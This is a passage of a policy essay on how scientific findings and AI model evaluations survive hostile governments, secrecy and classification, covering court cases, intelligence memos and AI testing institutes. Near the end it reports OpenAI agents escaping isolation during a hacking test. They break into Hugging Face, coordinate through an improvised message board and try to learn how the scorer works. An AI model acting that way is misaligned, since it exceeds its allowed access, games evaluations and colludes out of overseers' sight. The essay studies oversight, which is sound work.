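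Opposition parties went to the Supreme Court. On June 8 Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the ministry to resume publishing the full figures, citing the constitution's protection of health and access to public information. The ministry restored them the next day, and the full court later upheld the order. The gap had lasted less than a week, whereas Murphy's ruling came nine months after Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee. Moraes only had to tell officials to put back figures they had been publishing days earlier, without judging anyone's qualifications or waiting for new experts.

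Brazilians also had a second source. The ministry's totals came from the health departments of the 26 states and the federal district, which still had their own records. Six news organisations, including *Folha de S.Paulo* and *O Globo*, agreed to collect and add up those figures every day, and published their first count on June 8. Their count had the same flaws as the state data, which missed many deaths because tests were scarce. But the ministry could no longer hide the total, and people could have spotted a false official figure by comparing it with the journalists' count.

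The journalists could do this because the ministry had mainly added up numbers that others had collected. The Brazilian news organisations kept up their count until January 2023, more than two years after the ministry had restored its own. American medical societies had a harder job, since they had to review the evidence again and still could not add a vaccine to the federal programme. An AI evaluation is even harder to rebuild if the institute and the developer hold the only records of the test.

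## Must new leaders answer the findings they inherit?

Brazil's health ministry hid figures that it did not dispute. New leaders can also leave a finding online and reverse the decision it supported. American courts will then make the agency explain the reversal, but only if the decision had legal force, as a rule does. Even then, the agency can avoid answering the finding by arguing that it never had the legal power to act on it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in February 2026, when it rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

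### How a court compares old and new reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". *State Farm*, the 1983 car safety case, shows how this works after a change of president.

In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit passive restraints, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves, starting in 1982. The rule's record, the file of studies, data and comments behind it, included an estimate that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, President Reagan took office having promised to reduce the regulatory burden on the car industry. His administration rescinded the requirement in 1981. Insurance companies had a stake in the rule because they pay for crash injuries, and they sued.

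The department argued that carmakers now planned to fit nearly every car with detachable automatic belts, and that many owners would detach them. The justices asked whether the department's reasons followed from its evidence, without deciding how many lives the belts would save. All nine agreed that the department should have considered requiring airbags, which its own evidence showed to be effective. Five also held that it had been "too quick to dismiss" the benefits of automatic belts, since a belt that fastens itself stays fastened until someone detaches it.

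The Supreme Court told the department to keep the standard, amend it or reconsider the matter. The department wrote a new rule, which phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. The old evidence had survived under an administration that wanted to drop the requirement, although that administration also wrote the replacement.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court set out how much an agency must explain when it changes policy. The broadcasting regulator had decided that even a single swear word on television could be indecent, after years of letting isolated ones pass. An agency normally has to acknowledge such a change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better. It must explain in more detail if its new reasons contradict its earlier factual findings, or if people rely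 heavily on the old policy. The Court did not expect the regulator to run an experiment on how swearing harms children, but it distinguished this from failing to gather data that is easy to get.

Suppose an American department had adopted a rule keeping Model K, the imaginary AI model from earlier, off sensitive government networks, and had put the trial of 60 novices in the record. A new secretary who repealed the rule, claiming that Model K gives novices no meaningful help, would contradict the trial and have to explain why. A bare denial would probably fail, because the department could run another trial. But a secretary who accepted the result and argued that the model's benefits outweigh its risks would need only ordinary good reasons. A court would review either explanation only if someone harmed by the repeal sued, perhaps a state whose residents' records were on those networks.

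### How EPA rescinded the endangerment finding

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles if they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the act and directed EPA to decide whether they were dangerous (Carbon Brief, *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*). In December 2009 EPA found that they were. The finding obliged EPA to write rules limiting emissions, though it set no limits itself.

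EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare lasted 16 years. EPA rejected petitions against it in 2010 and 2022, a federal appeals court upheld it in 2012, and the first Trump administration left it in place when loosening vehicle standards.

On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered a review of the finding. In August 2025, EPA published a proposal to rescind it, challenging both its legal basis and its science. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal*, the scientific part repeatedly drew on a report by the Energy Department's Climate Working Group, the five scientists chosen by Secretary Chris Wright. The National Academies responded that September with a review, concluding that the evidence of harm was even stronger than in 2009.

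EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA wrote that its administrator still had concerns about the 2009 science but was making no new finding about it. EPA added in a footnote that it was not relying on the Climate Working Group's report "for any aspect of this final action", partly because of commenters' concerns. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Judge William Young had ruled two weeks earlier that the Energy Department formed the group unlawfully, but he dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the department had broken the law.

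The rescission instead rests on four main arguments:

- "Air pollution" in the act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes global warming.
- EPA may not issue a finding of danger separately from the standards it leads to, or judge the danger of the whole world's emissions separately from what new American vehicles contribute.
- Congress must clearly authorise an agency to settle a question of such economic and political importance, and it did not.
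- Vehicle standards are futile because they would barely affect the climate.

EPA maintains that any one of these arguments is enough, so its opponents may have to defeat them all.

The first three let EPA avoid the more detailed explanation that *Fox* requires for contradicting earlier factual findings, because a new reading of a statute contradicts none. EPA treated reliance on the old rules similarly, arguing that an agency without legal authority has no discretion to phase a programme out. It also cited Rehnquist's opinion in *State Farm* to support its view that the 2024 election was reason enough to revisit its legal interpretations.

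The futility argument does depend on facts. EPA calculated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037°C by 2100, and sea-level rise by 1.4 centimetres. It called these effects too small to matter, partly because measured global temperature had varied by 0.14°C over the previous decade. That comparison is weak because year-to-year variation does not make a lasting change harmless. Almost any single source also looks small beside the world's total, and in 2009 EPA had put American vehicles at 4.3% of global emissions and argued that every contributor had to do its part. EPA's argument about cost is better. Its *Final Rule* (2026) page puts the savings from repeal at more than $1.3 trillion, and elected leaders may reasonably ask whether a small effect is worth that much. EPA's climate calculation also assumes that standard climate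 models are valid, so the agency ended up relying on the science it had proposed to reject.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Health and environmental groups sued on February 18, 2026, the day EPA published the rule, and 24 states followed in March. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, states and environmental groups also asked EPA in April to reconsider the rule because it had done technical analysis after the public comment period closed.

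The case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April the federal appeals court in Washington set deadlines only for preliminary motions. In July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA could redo the futility analysis. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects them of stalling until a new president can reverse the repeal in 2029. Their stated reason is serious, since nobody outside EPA had a chance to comment on the new calculations. By mid-August the court had not scheduled the main written arguments (Watts Up With That?, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). The repeal took effect in April, and no ruling on whether it is lawful was known as of early December.

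If the courts accept that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, later administrations could not use the act to regulate them. That would limit the finding's future use more than a scientific reversal would have. A later EPA could correct bad science itself, but restoring its authority would require Congress to change the statute or the Supreme Court to overrule its own reading of it.

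The administration is meanwhile relying on what remains of the old policy in court. Oil companies want the Supreme Court to stop a Colorado lawsuit over climate damage, and the Justice Department supports them by arguing that EPA, not the states, is the main regulator of greenhouse gases. As evidence, its lawyers pointed out that EPA had not repealed its endangerment finding for power plants and other stationary sources. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, reported that the planned repeal of power-plant standards had been in White House review since May, and suggested that the lawsuit might be delaying it. That motive is unproven, but the court argument does give the government a reason to keep the finding for now.

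### Who enforces scientific integrity?

Most federal science agencies also adopted scientific-integrity policies in the few years after President Obama called for them in 2009. These policies generally forbid officials to suppress or alter findings for political reasons, and set up a way to investigate complaints. They still let leaders reject the scientists' policy advice.

These integrity policies are weakly enforced. In 2020, an outside panel concluded that Neil Jacobs, the weather agency's acting head, had violated its policy when the agency disavowed its own forecasters after Hurricane Dorian. He is not known to have been punished, and the Senate confirmed him as head of the agency in 2025. Outsiders generally cannot enforce these policies in court, and Congress has never passed a bill to write them into law.

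It therefore matters who handles complaints. In 2021 President Biden told agencies to give the lead role to a senior career employee. Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on May 23, 2025, gave it to a political appointee chosen by the agency head. That appointee oversees investigations, can have scientific information corrected and can refer staff for discipline. The order also restored the policies in force the day before Biden took office, until agencies wrote new ones.

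The order's rationale is that government science had lost the public's trust and often could not be reproduced. It cites pandemic guidance on reopening schools, which included edits from a teachers' union, and worst-case assumptions about whales that a court had rejected. It also criticises agencies for treating a very high emissions scenario as likely. The order calls for science that is reproducible, open about uncertainty, free of conflicts of interest and reviewed by unbiased peers. Few scientists would object to these standards. It is also reasonable to want someone accountable to the president to answer for an agency's mistakes.

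Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, mainly because of who would enforce it. An appointee of leaders who dislike a finding can declare that it fails the standard. Critics also point out that researchers cannot repeat some valuable studies, such as those of an oil spill's effects on health. Two months after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department published the Climate Working Group's report, and a court later had to order the release of the group's records. This gives the critics some support, because it suggests that officials may apply the order's standards less strictly to work they like, but it doesn't show that the order was a pretext.

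A hostile appointee could easily attack AI evaluations by pointing out that outsiders cannot reproduce the Model K trial without the private test material and the retired model. Giving vetted outsiders access to both would address this objection, but the appointee could withdraw the report instead.

### When a court has nothing to review

Courts can review an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it has legal consequences, and a report by itself usually has none. In 1993 EPA published a report classifying second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. Tobacco companies sued, and in 1998 a trial judge threw out much of it, ruling that EPA had selected its evidence to fit its conclusion. In 2002 an appeals court reversed that decision without settling the scientific dispute, holding that courts could not review the report because it imposed no legal duties.

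The smoking report had no legal force, which protected it from the industry's legal challenge but would also have prevented health groups from suing if a later EPA had disowned it. The same applies to an AI institute's findings. If the Model K result exists only in a report, a new secretary can call the model harmless without having to justify that claim in court.

As of early December 2026, no US federal, state or EU rule is known to depend on an AI institute's evaluation of a particular model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on frontier models, require developers to publish their own safety plans, and whether they apply depends on the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue. A US defence law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to keep the Chinese company DeepSeek's models off its systems. The American AI centre had criticised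 those models' security three months earlier, but the law identifies them by developer, so it would still apply if the centre withdrew its evaluation.

The EU comes closest to requiring new leaders to answer the findings they inherit. Under the AI Act, if an evaluation by the AI Office raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and is not known to have restricted a model under them. If it did, EU law would require a later Commission to give reasons for lifting the restriction. But the developer would have no motive to sue, and EU courts rarely let third parties challenge a decision addressed to someone else. American law more readily allows outsiders to sue, as insurers did in *State Farm*.

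Rapid AI progress would make even a rule based on an evaluation easier to repeal. The evidence for passive restraints was still useful in 1983 because cars had changed little since 1977. A secretary who repealed the Model K rule after two years could truthfully say that hardly anyone still used the model, and a court would probably accept that as a good reason. A rule that required every new model to pass a current test before departments could use it would be harder to dismiss as out of date, if someone kept updating the test.

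## When is secrecy justified, and how can a secret assessment survive?

A government may have to defend repealing a rule in court, but it may never have to defend classifying evidence, because few people will know it has done so. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help someone repeat the attack. But most of the danger comes from revealing the method, and governments can usually publish the result without it. A report that must stay secret is most likely to survive if people outside the leadership know it exists and hold a copy.

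### What a detailed report could give away

An attacker would learn almost nothing from the success rates in the imaginary Model K trial, but a lot from the logs, which record which requests worked and the instructions the model produced. Biological tests are more sensitive still, because defenders can repair a network once they know its weakness, but a method for making a virus more dangerous could remain useful to an attacker for decades.

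Secrecy also protects the test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, mostly criticizes official secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers also have information to protect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies in the new US review may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break it. Because companies give access voluntarily, one that expected its rivals to read the answers could stop cooperating.

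Sometimes even a bare result could help an attacker. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits, and that it completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A criminal could use those findings to choose a model. Publishing them was still sensible, because the developer was about to let anyone download the model and defenders needed the warning. The case for silence is stronger when testers find a flaw in a closed model's safeguards that the developer can still fix.

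### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, had 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing of models.

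The order directs officials to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence gives the NSA director, after consulting other officials, the final say over "such a determination". Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, takes this to mean deciding when to share assessments, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean deciding which models are covered. The second reading fits the wording better because the previous sentence uses "determine" for the threshold. On either reading, the order does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public what the tests found.

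The order doesn't mention CAISI or require it to stop publishing. That instruction came separately, and the public learned the reasons for it second-hand. Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's story links the instruction to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could be misused. The White House told the Journal that its AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which doesn't explain why the reports had to stop.

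The White House says it finalised its framework for reviewing models on August 1, but it has not published the framework. The AI Now Institute, a research group, relays a report that only participating companies can see the details. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, the White House argued that security tests could contain classified information, which is a good reason to withhold the classified parts. It also said that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is not a security reason.

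### The case for publishing

Budd wrote to two White House officials on June 26 asking them to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA should take part in testing and that foreign adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, including the private groups that AI companies rely on to look for weaknesses. He also pointed out that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. His support matters because he belongs to the president's party and shares its security concerns.

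Janet Egan, who studies AI and national security, made a similar point in a post that Marcus (2026) shared. She thinks it is essential to involve security agencies, but that hiding the centre's evaluations just means "fewer eyes on the science".

The Kimi K3 assessment shows how those extra readers can help. It discloses that its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and that the simulated network had no active defenders. An outside specialist can therefore see that the estimate is shaky and that the network test may overstate what the model could do to a well-guarded company. An official who received only a classified score might not know to ask about these limits. Britain's AISI also published results in July for two open-weight models, using tasks at four levels of difficulty. Results like these can show roughly where a model starts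 to fail without teaching anyone how to carry out an attack.

Security concerns also do not explain some of the missing findings. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. The administration itself had told the centre, in its AI plan, to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". It is hard to see how a hacker could use them. The centre may have lacked staff or time, but Khanna had to ask the commerce secretary for the reason.

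### What a finding loses when it is secret

A secret finding has few readers, and they mostly work for the leaders who might want to suppress it. If the Model K report were classified and the minister called the model harmless, a scientist could not quote the report in reply without risking prosecution. Outsiders could not repeat the trial, since they would not know how the institute ran it. The minister could also release the reassuring parts and withhold the rest.

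Executive Order 14409 adds to the problem because, as the Federation of American Scientists reads it, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, which leaves no independent expert to catch a mistake. Hickok expects participating companies to learn their own scores while the public does not. Companies would then have a strong incentive to advertise good scores and keep quiet about bad ones.

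American freedom-of-information law, like Britain's, exempts classified and commercially sensitive material. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the group's lawsuit for records about the review framework. The group requested them on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of interest blacked out. Delay can be as damaging as refusal. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the value of these records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review.

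### The Venezuela assessment

In 2025 a secret finding survived a hostile leadership, though partly by luck. The Trump administration wanted to use the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Its legal case depended heavily on whether Venezuela's government directed the gang. The National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government did not direct the gang.

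CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* reconstructs the events from press reports. The council finished its first assessment in late February. Trump invoked the law on March 15, and the New York Times reported the assessment's conclusion five days later. On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told the council to "rethink" the assessment. On April 3 he wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

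The National Intelligence Council's second version, *Venezuela* (2025), dated April 7, kept the main conclusion. FBI analysts partly dissented, saying that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies abroad. Most other agencies did not believe the intelligence behind that view. That intelligence came from interviews with detained migrants who had reasons to say what their questioners wanted to hear.

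CSIS points out that Kent may have had a legitimate reason to ask for an update, because new interviews had come in since February. Policymakers often ask analysts to reconsider an assessment. But Kent's April 3 email was about protecting two politicians, which is not a reason to change an assessment.

Gabbard's office released a redacted copy of the memo on May 5, ten days after the Freedom of the Press Foundation had requested it. On May 13 Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof (Lillis, *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*). Her office said they opposed Trump but gave no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*). It did not accuse them of a technical error. Other analysts could easily conclude from the timing that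 the two were fired because of the memo, though the timing doesn't prove it.

By then the government could no longer withdraw the text, but it could still contradict it. The Indiana Lawyer's *Declassified intelligence memo contradicts Trump's claims linking gang to Venezuelan government* reports that Gabbard's spokeswoman pointed to an earlier post saying the gang acted with the Venezuelan government's support. In June, lawyers for Venezuelans facing deportation tried to use the memo in a federal appeals court. The ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025) says the government had relied heavily on an FBI assessment without submitting the other agencies' contrary view. The government opposed adding the memo to the case.

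The memo survived because the analysts refused to change its conclusion and because outsiders learned from leaks what to request. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FOIA win by FPF undermines new DOJ policy on journalists and sources* (2025), the foundation wanted to check the government's claim that the press reports were harmful enough to justify new leak rules. The speed of the release is harder to explain, but Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Recent leaks reinforce why journalist-source confidentiality needs protecting* relays a New York Times report that Kent thought the memo vindicated the administration. If so, the public got to read it because an official misjudged what it said, and the heavily redacted AI records are probably a better guide to what a requester can expect.

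It also helped that the memo showed how the analysts had weighed their sources and where the FBI disagreed, so a reader could follow much of the reasoning despite the redactions. An AI evaluation would be much harder to judge if its method were redacted.

### Disclosing a result without its method

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will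 not publish their methods.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its findings were less dangerous. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and on a deliberately shortened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected a system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders can easily check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed and takes more expert effort to confirm.

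Withholding the method in December prevented the public from making such checks, but the announcement was still useful because organisations can move to the newer standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Partial disclosure works well when people can protect themselves without knowing the details.

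The US government also backed the result publicly, in a December 2 announcement that, according to Anthropic, referred to the same discoveries. A future American official who wanted to deny them would have to contradict that announcement as well as two companies. But the government had been working closely with the companies, so its support is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

The lack of detail has already caused confusion. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US notices issued on December 2. In one, the NSA and two other bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Outsiders can't tell, because the companies have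 restricted access to their findings.

A company with a practical attack could prove that the attack works without revealing the method. An outsider would create a new key and challenge the company to forge a signature for that key, which only someone with a working attack could do. AI institutes could similarly let a vetted outsider design a new mock network and watch whether the model breaks in. This kind of test would not work for an attack that exists only on paper, which an expert with security clearance would have to check.

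### How to protect a secret report

Most AI evaluations contain some material that is safe to publish and some that isn't, so a law could set a different rule for each part. For Model K, it might look like this:

| Part of the evaluation | Who receives it at once | When the public can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Result, uncertainty, model version and outline of the method | Everyone | Immediately |
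| Logs of successful break-ins | Legislative committee and cleared reviewers | After defenders have had time to fix the weaknesses |
| The mock network | Cleared reviewers | When the institute retires the test |
| The developer's trade secrets | Cleared reviewers | When they have lost their commercial value |
| Any details that would help someone make a weapon | A small cleared group | No fixed date, but regular review |

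A summary would be public, and the rest would go into a classified annex. The scientists who ran the trial should write and sign both, because a summary by someone else can depart from the evidence. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the public version of a 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons had dropped caveats that were in the classified one, which readers of the public version could not have known.

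The law should also require the institute to send the full report to a legislative committee by a fixed date. Budd and Khanna cited press reports when they asked about the halt at CAISI, which suggests that Congress could not rely on being told officially. US law already requires the executive branch to keep two congressional committees informed about intelligence activities. That requirement might cover the NSA's benchmark, but not normally a testing centre in the Commerce Department. Committee members generally cannot discuss classified reports in public, but they can question officials, and they would know if a minister's public statements were false. Members of the opposition need their own access, since a committee led by the minister's allies might never open the report.

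A time limit would end secrecy unless someone acts to extend it. After 90 days, for example, the institute would have to publish the logs unless an official signed a new explanation of the harm publication would cause. Security researchers commonly give software companies about that long to fix a flaw before describing it in public. A fixed limit would be reckless for biological methods, so those need regular review instead. The institute should rarely delay publishing the result itself, because findings about frontier models go out of date quickly.

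Someone other than the institute's head should decide whether an extension is justified and check that the summary matches the annex. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't need AI developers' money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which could cancel a contract after an unwelcome review. A reviewer appointed and paid by the legislature would be harder to pressure.

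Finally, the institute could keep a sealed, dated record of each secret report and publish a list of the reports' dates and serial numbers, so that nobody would need a leak to know what to request. The Venezuela memo had both, which helped people identify it once they knew it existed. The list could also include a digital fingerprint of each report, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the text. The string does not reveal the contents of a long report, but changing even one comma would produce a different string. If a minister later released an altered version, anyone could run the formula on it and see that the fingerprint did not match.

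A redacted copy would not match the full report's fingerprint, so the institute should fingerprint each section separately and keep secret details in as few sections as possible. A fingerprint cannot show that a finding was correct, and it is useless if someone destroys every copy of the report. The committee should therefore keep its copy in its own safe, where the minister cannot order anyone to destroy it.

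## Can bodies outside one government keep AI findings authoritative?

Keeping a report in a legislature's safe protects it from a minister, but not from a party that controls both the ministry and the legislature. Foreign institutes, private evaluators and American states are harder for one leadership to interfere with. They can already keep published findings available and recheck findings about open-weight models. But only the European Commission, which can demand access by law, has a firm right to test an unreleased model or regain access to a retired one.

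| Outside holder | Who appoints and pays | Access to models | Who could silence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair and provides the staff | None; it reviews existing research | British ministers, by withdrawing the staff |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly appoints members; UN staff support them | None; it reviews existing research | The Assembly, by changing the members or ending the panel |
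| Several institutes testing together | Each government runs and funds its own | Open-weight models freely, others by agreement | Each government, but only for its own institute |
| METR, a non-profit evaluator | Its own board; donors | Whatever the developer allows | The developer, by refusing access |
| Auditors under state law | Normally the developer being audited | What the law and the audit contract provide | Congress, by overriding the state law |

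### Two international reports

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a review of the evidence on advanced AI. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser for the second report.

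The advisers can comment on the report but have no veto. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) describes their contribution as "technical feedback only", and a summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) says the report's independent experts had "full discretion" over its content. If disagreement persists, the report can note dissenting views, according to the UK Government's notice on its procedures (*International AI Safety Report*, 2024).

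The UN's climate panel gives governments much more control than Bengio's report does, because they approve its summary for policymakers line by line. They can soften sentences, but the result is then awkward for them to disown. Governments are less committed to Bengio's report, which can be written more freely as a result. The United States had a nominee on the panel for Bengio's first report and declined to back the second, which was published anyway.

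The report's administration is more vulnerable. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the report's secretariat is within Britain's AISI. A minister who disliked the report would have no right to rewrite it, but could reassign the people who organise it.

The UN panel has a broader base. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. They serve in a personal capacity. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly voted on the list he recommended. New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote and then voted against the appointments, which passed 117 to 2.

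No single government can dismiss these experts, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) makes the panel responsible for content and publication. However, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, all 40 terms end on February 11, 2029. A future secretary-general and a majority of the Assembly could therefore replace the whole panel then without dismissing anyone, which staggered terms would have made harder.

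Neither body tests models, so both depend on what others release. If they had cited the trial of Model K, the imaginary AI model from earlier, the minister could delete the original report, but its main numbers would still be in documents that governments around the world had received. If the trial was still "under review", they would have nothing to cite. Both bodies are also slow for a field in which hacking ability doubles within months. The UN panel must publish one report a year, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), though the panel also plans shorter briefs in between.

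### When several institutes run the same test

Government institutes can produce new evidence together. In 2025 Singapore's institute led a test of two open-weight models with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the EU. They tested the models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people also reviewed them.

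The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and the size of the gap depended on the type of harm. The automated grader also disagreed with the human reviewers in some cases. An institute working alone in one language, with only an automated grader, could have missed both problems.

The exercise helps a finding survive mainly because several governments hold the prompts, answers and grades. If a minister withdrew one country from the exercise, the others could still publish. This exercise went ahead without the American institute.

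Joint publication may also give an institute some protection from political pressure at home. The American centre and AISI released their Kimi K3 assessment after the reported June instruction to stop publishing. But the centre also published a report alone in July, so the partnership may have made no difference.

Joint testing is easiest with open-weight models. For a closed model, each institute needs the developer's agreement, and confidentiality terms may stop it from sharing results with its partners. Most of these institutes have weak legal protection at home, so a joint test is safer only if their governments don't all become hostile at once.

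### What OpenAI let METR see

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is independent of government ministers but still depends on AI developers. In July 2026, during a hacking test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

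OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe their terms, so outsiders know unusually well what a developer granted:

- The three investigators planned two days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.
- They could answer seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The list excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.
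- They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.
- METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms.

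The return visits made the findings much stronger. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader one. They then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to an agent in their data, and estimated from the results that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Tracing random messages this way is a good test of whether a company has handed over a fair sample.

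The restrictions still mattered. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account or checked its claims. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read transcripts that were often millions of words long. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

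Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time.

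That goes too far as a verdict on this report. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed a conclusion, and according to the report's first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. But the commenter is right about the next investigation, because OpenAI can decline to allow it. An evaluator outside government is free of the minister's control but depends on the company whose model it is testing.

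### What a stranger needs to check a result

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the incident with the same model. Outsiders could still check parts of METR's analysis without rerunning the test if OpenAI released the transcripts.

An outside reviewer with the logs and the scoring code can rescore a test, checking whether the model did what the report describes and whether it was scored correctly. To find out whether the result was a fluke, the reviewer has to rerun the test, which also requires the same version of the model, the exact prompts and settings, and a working copy of the test environment, including any tools the model could use.

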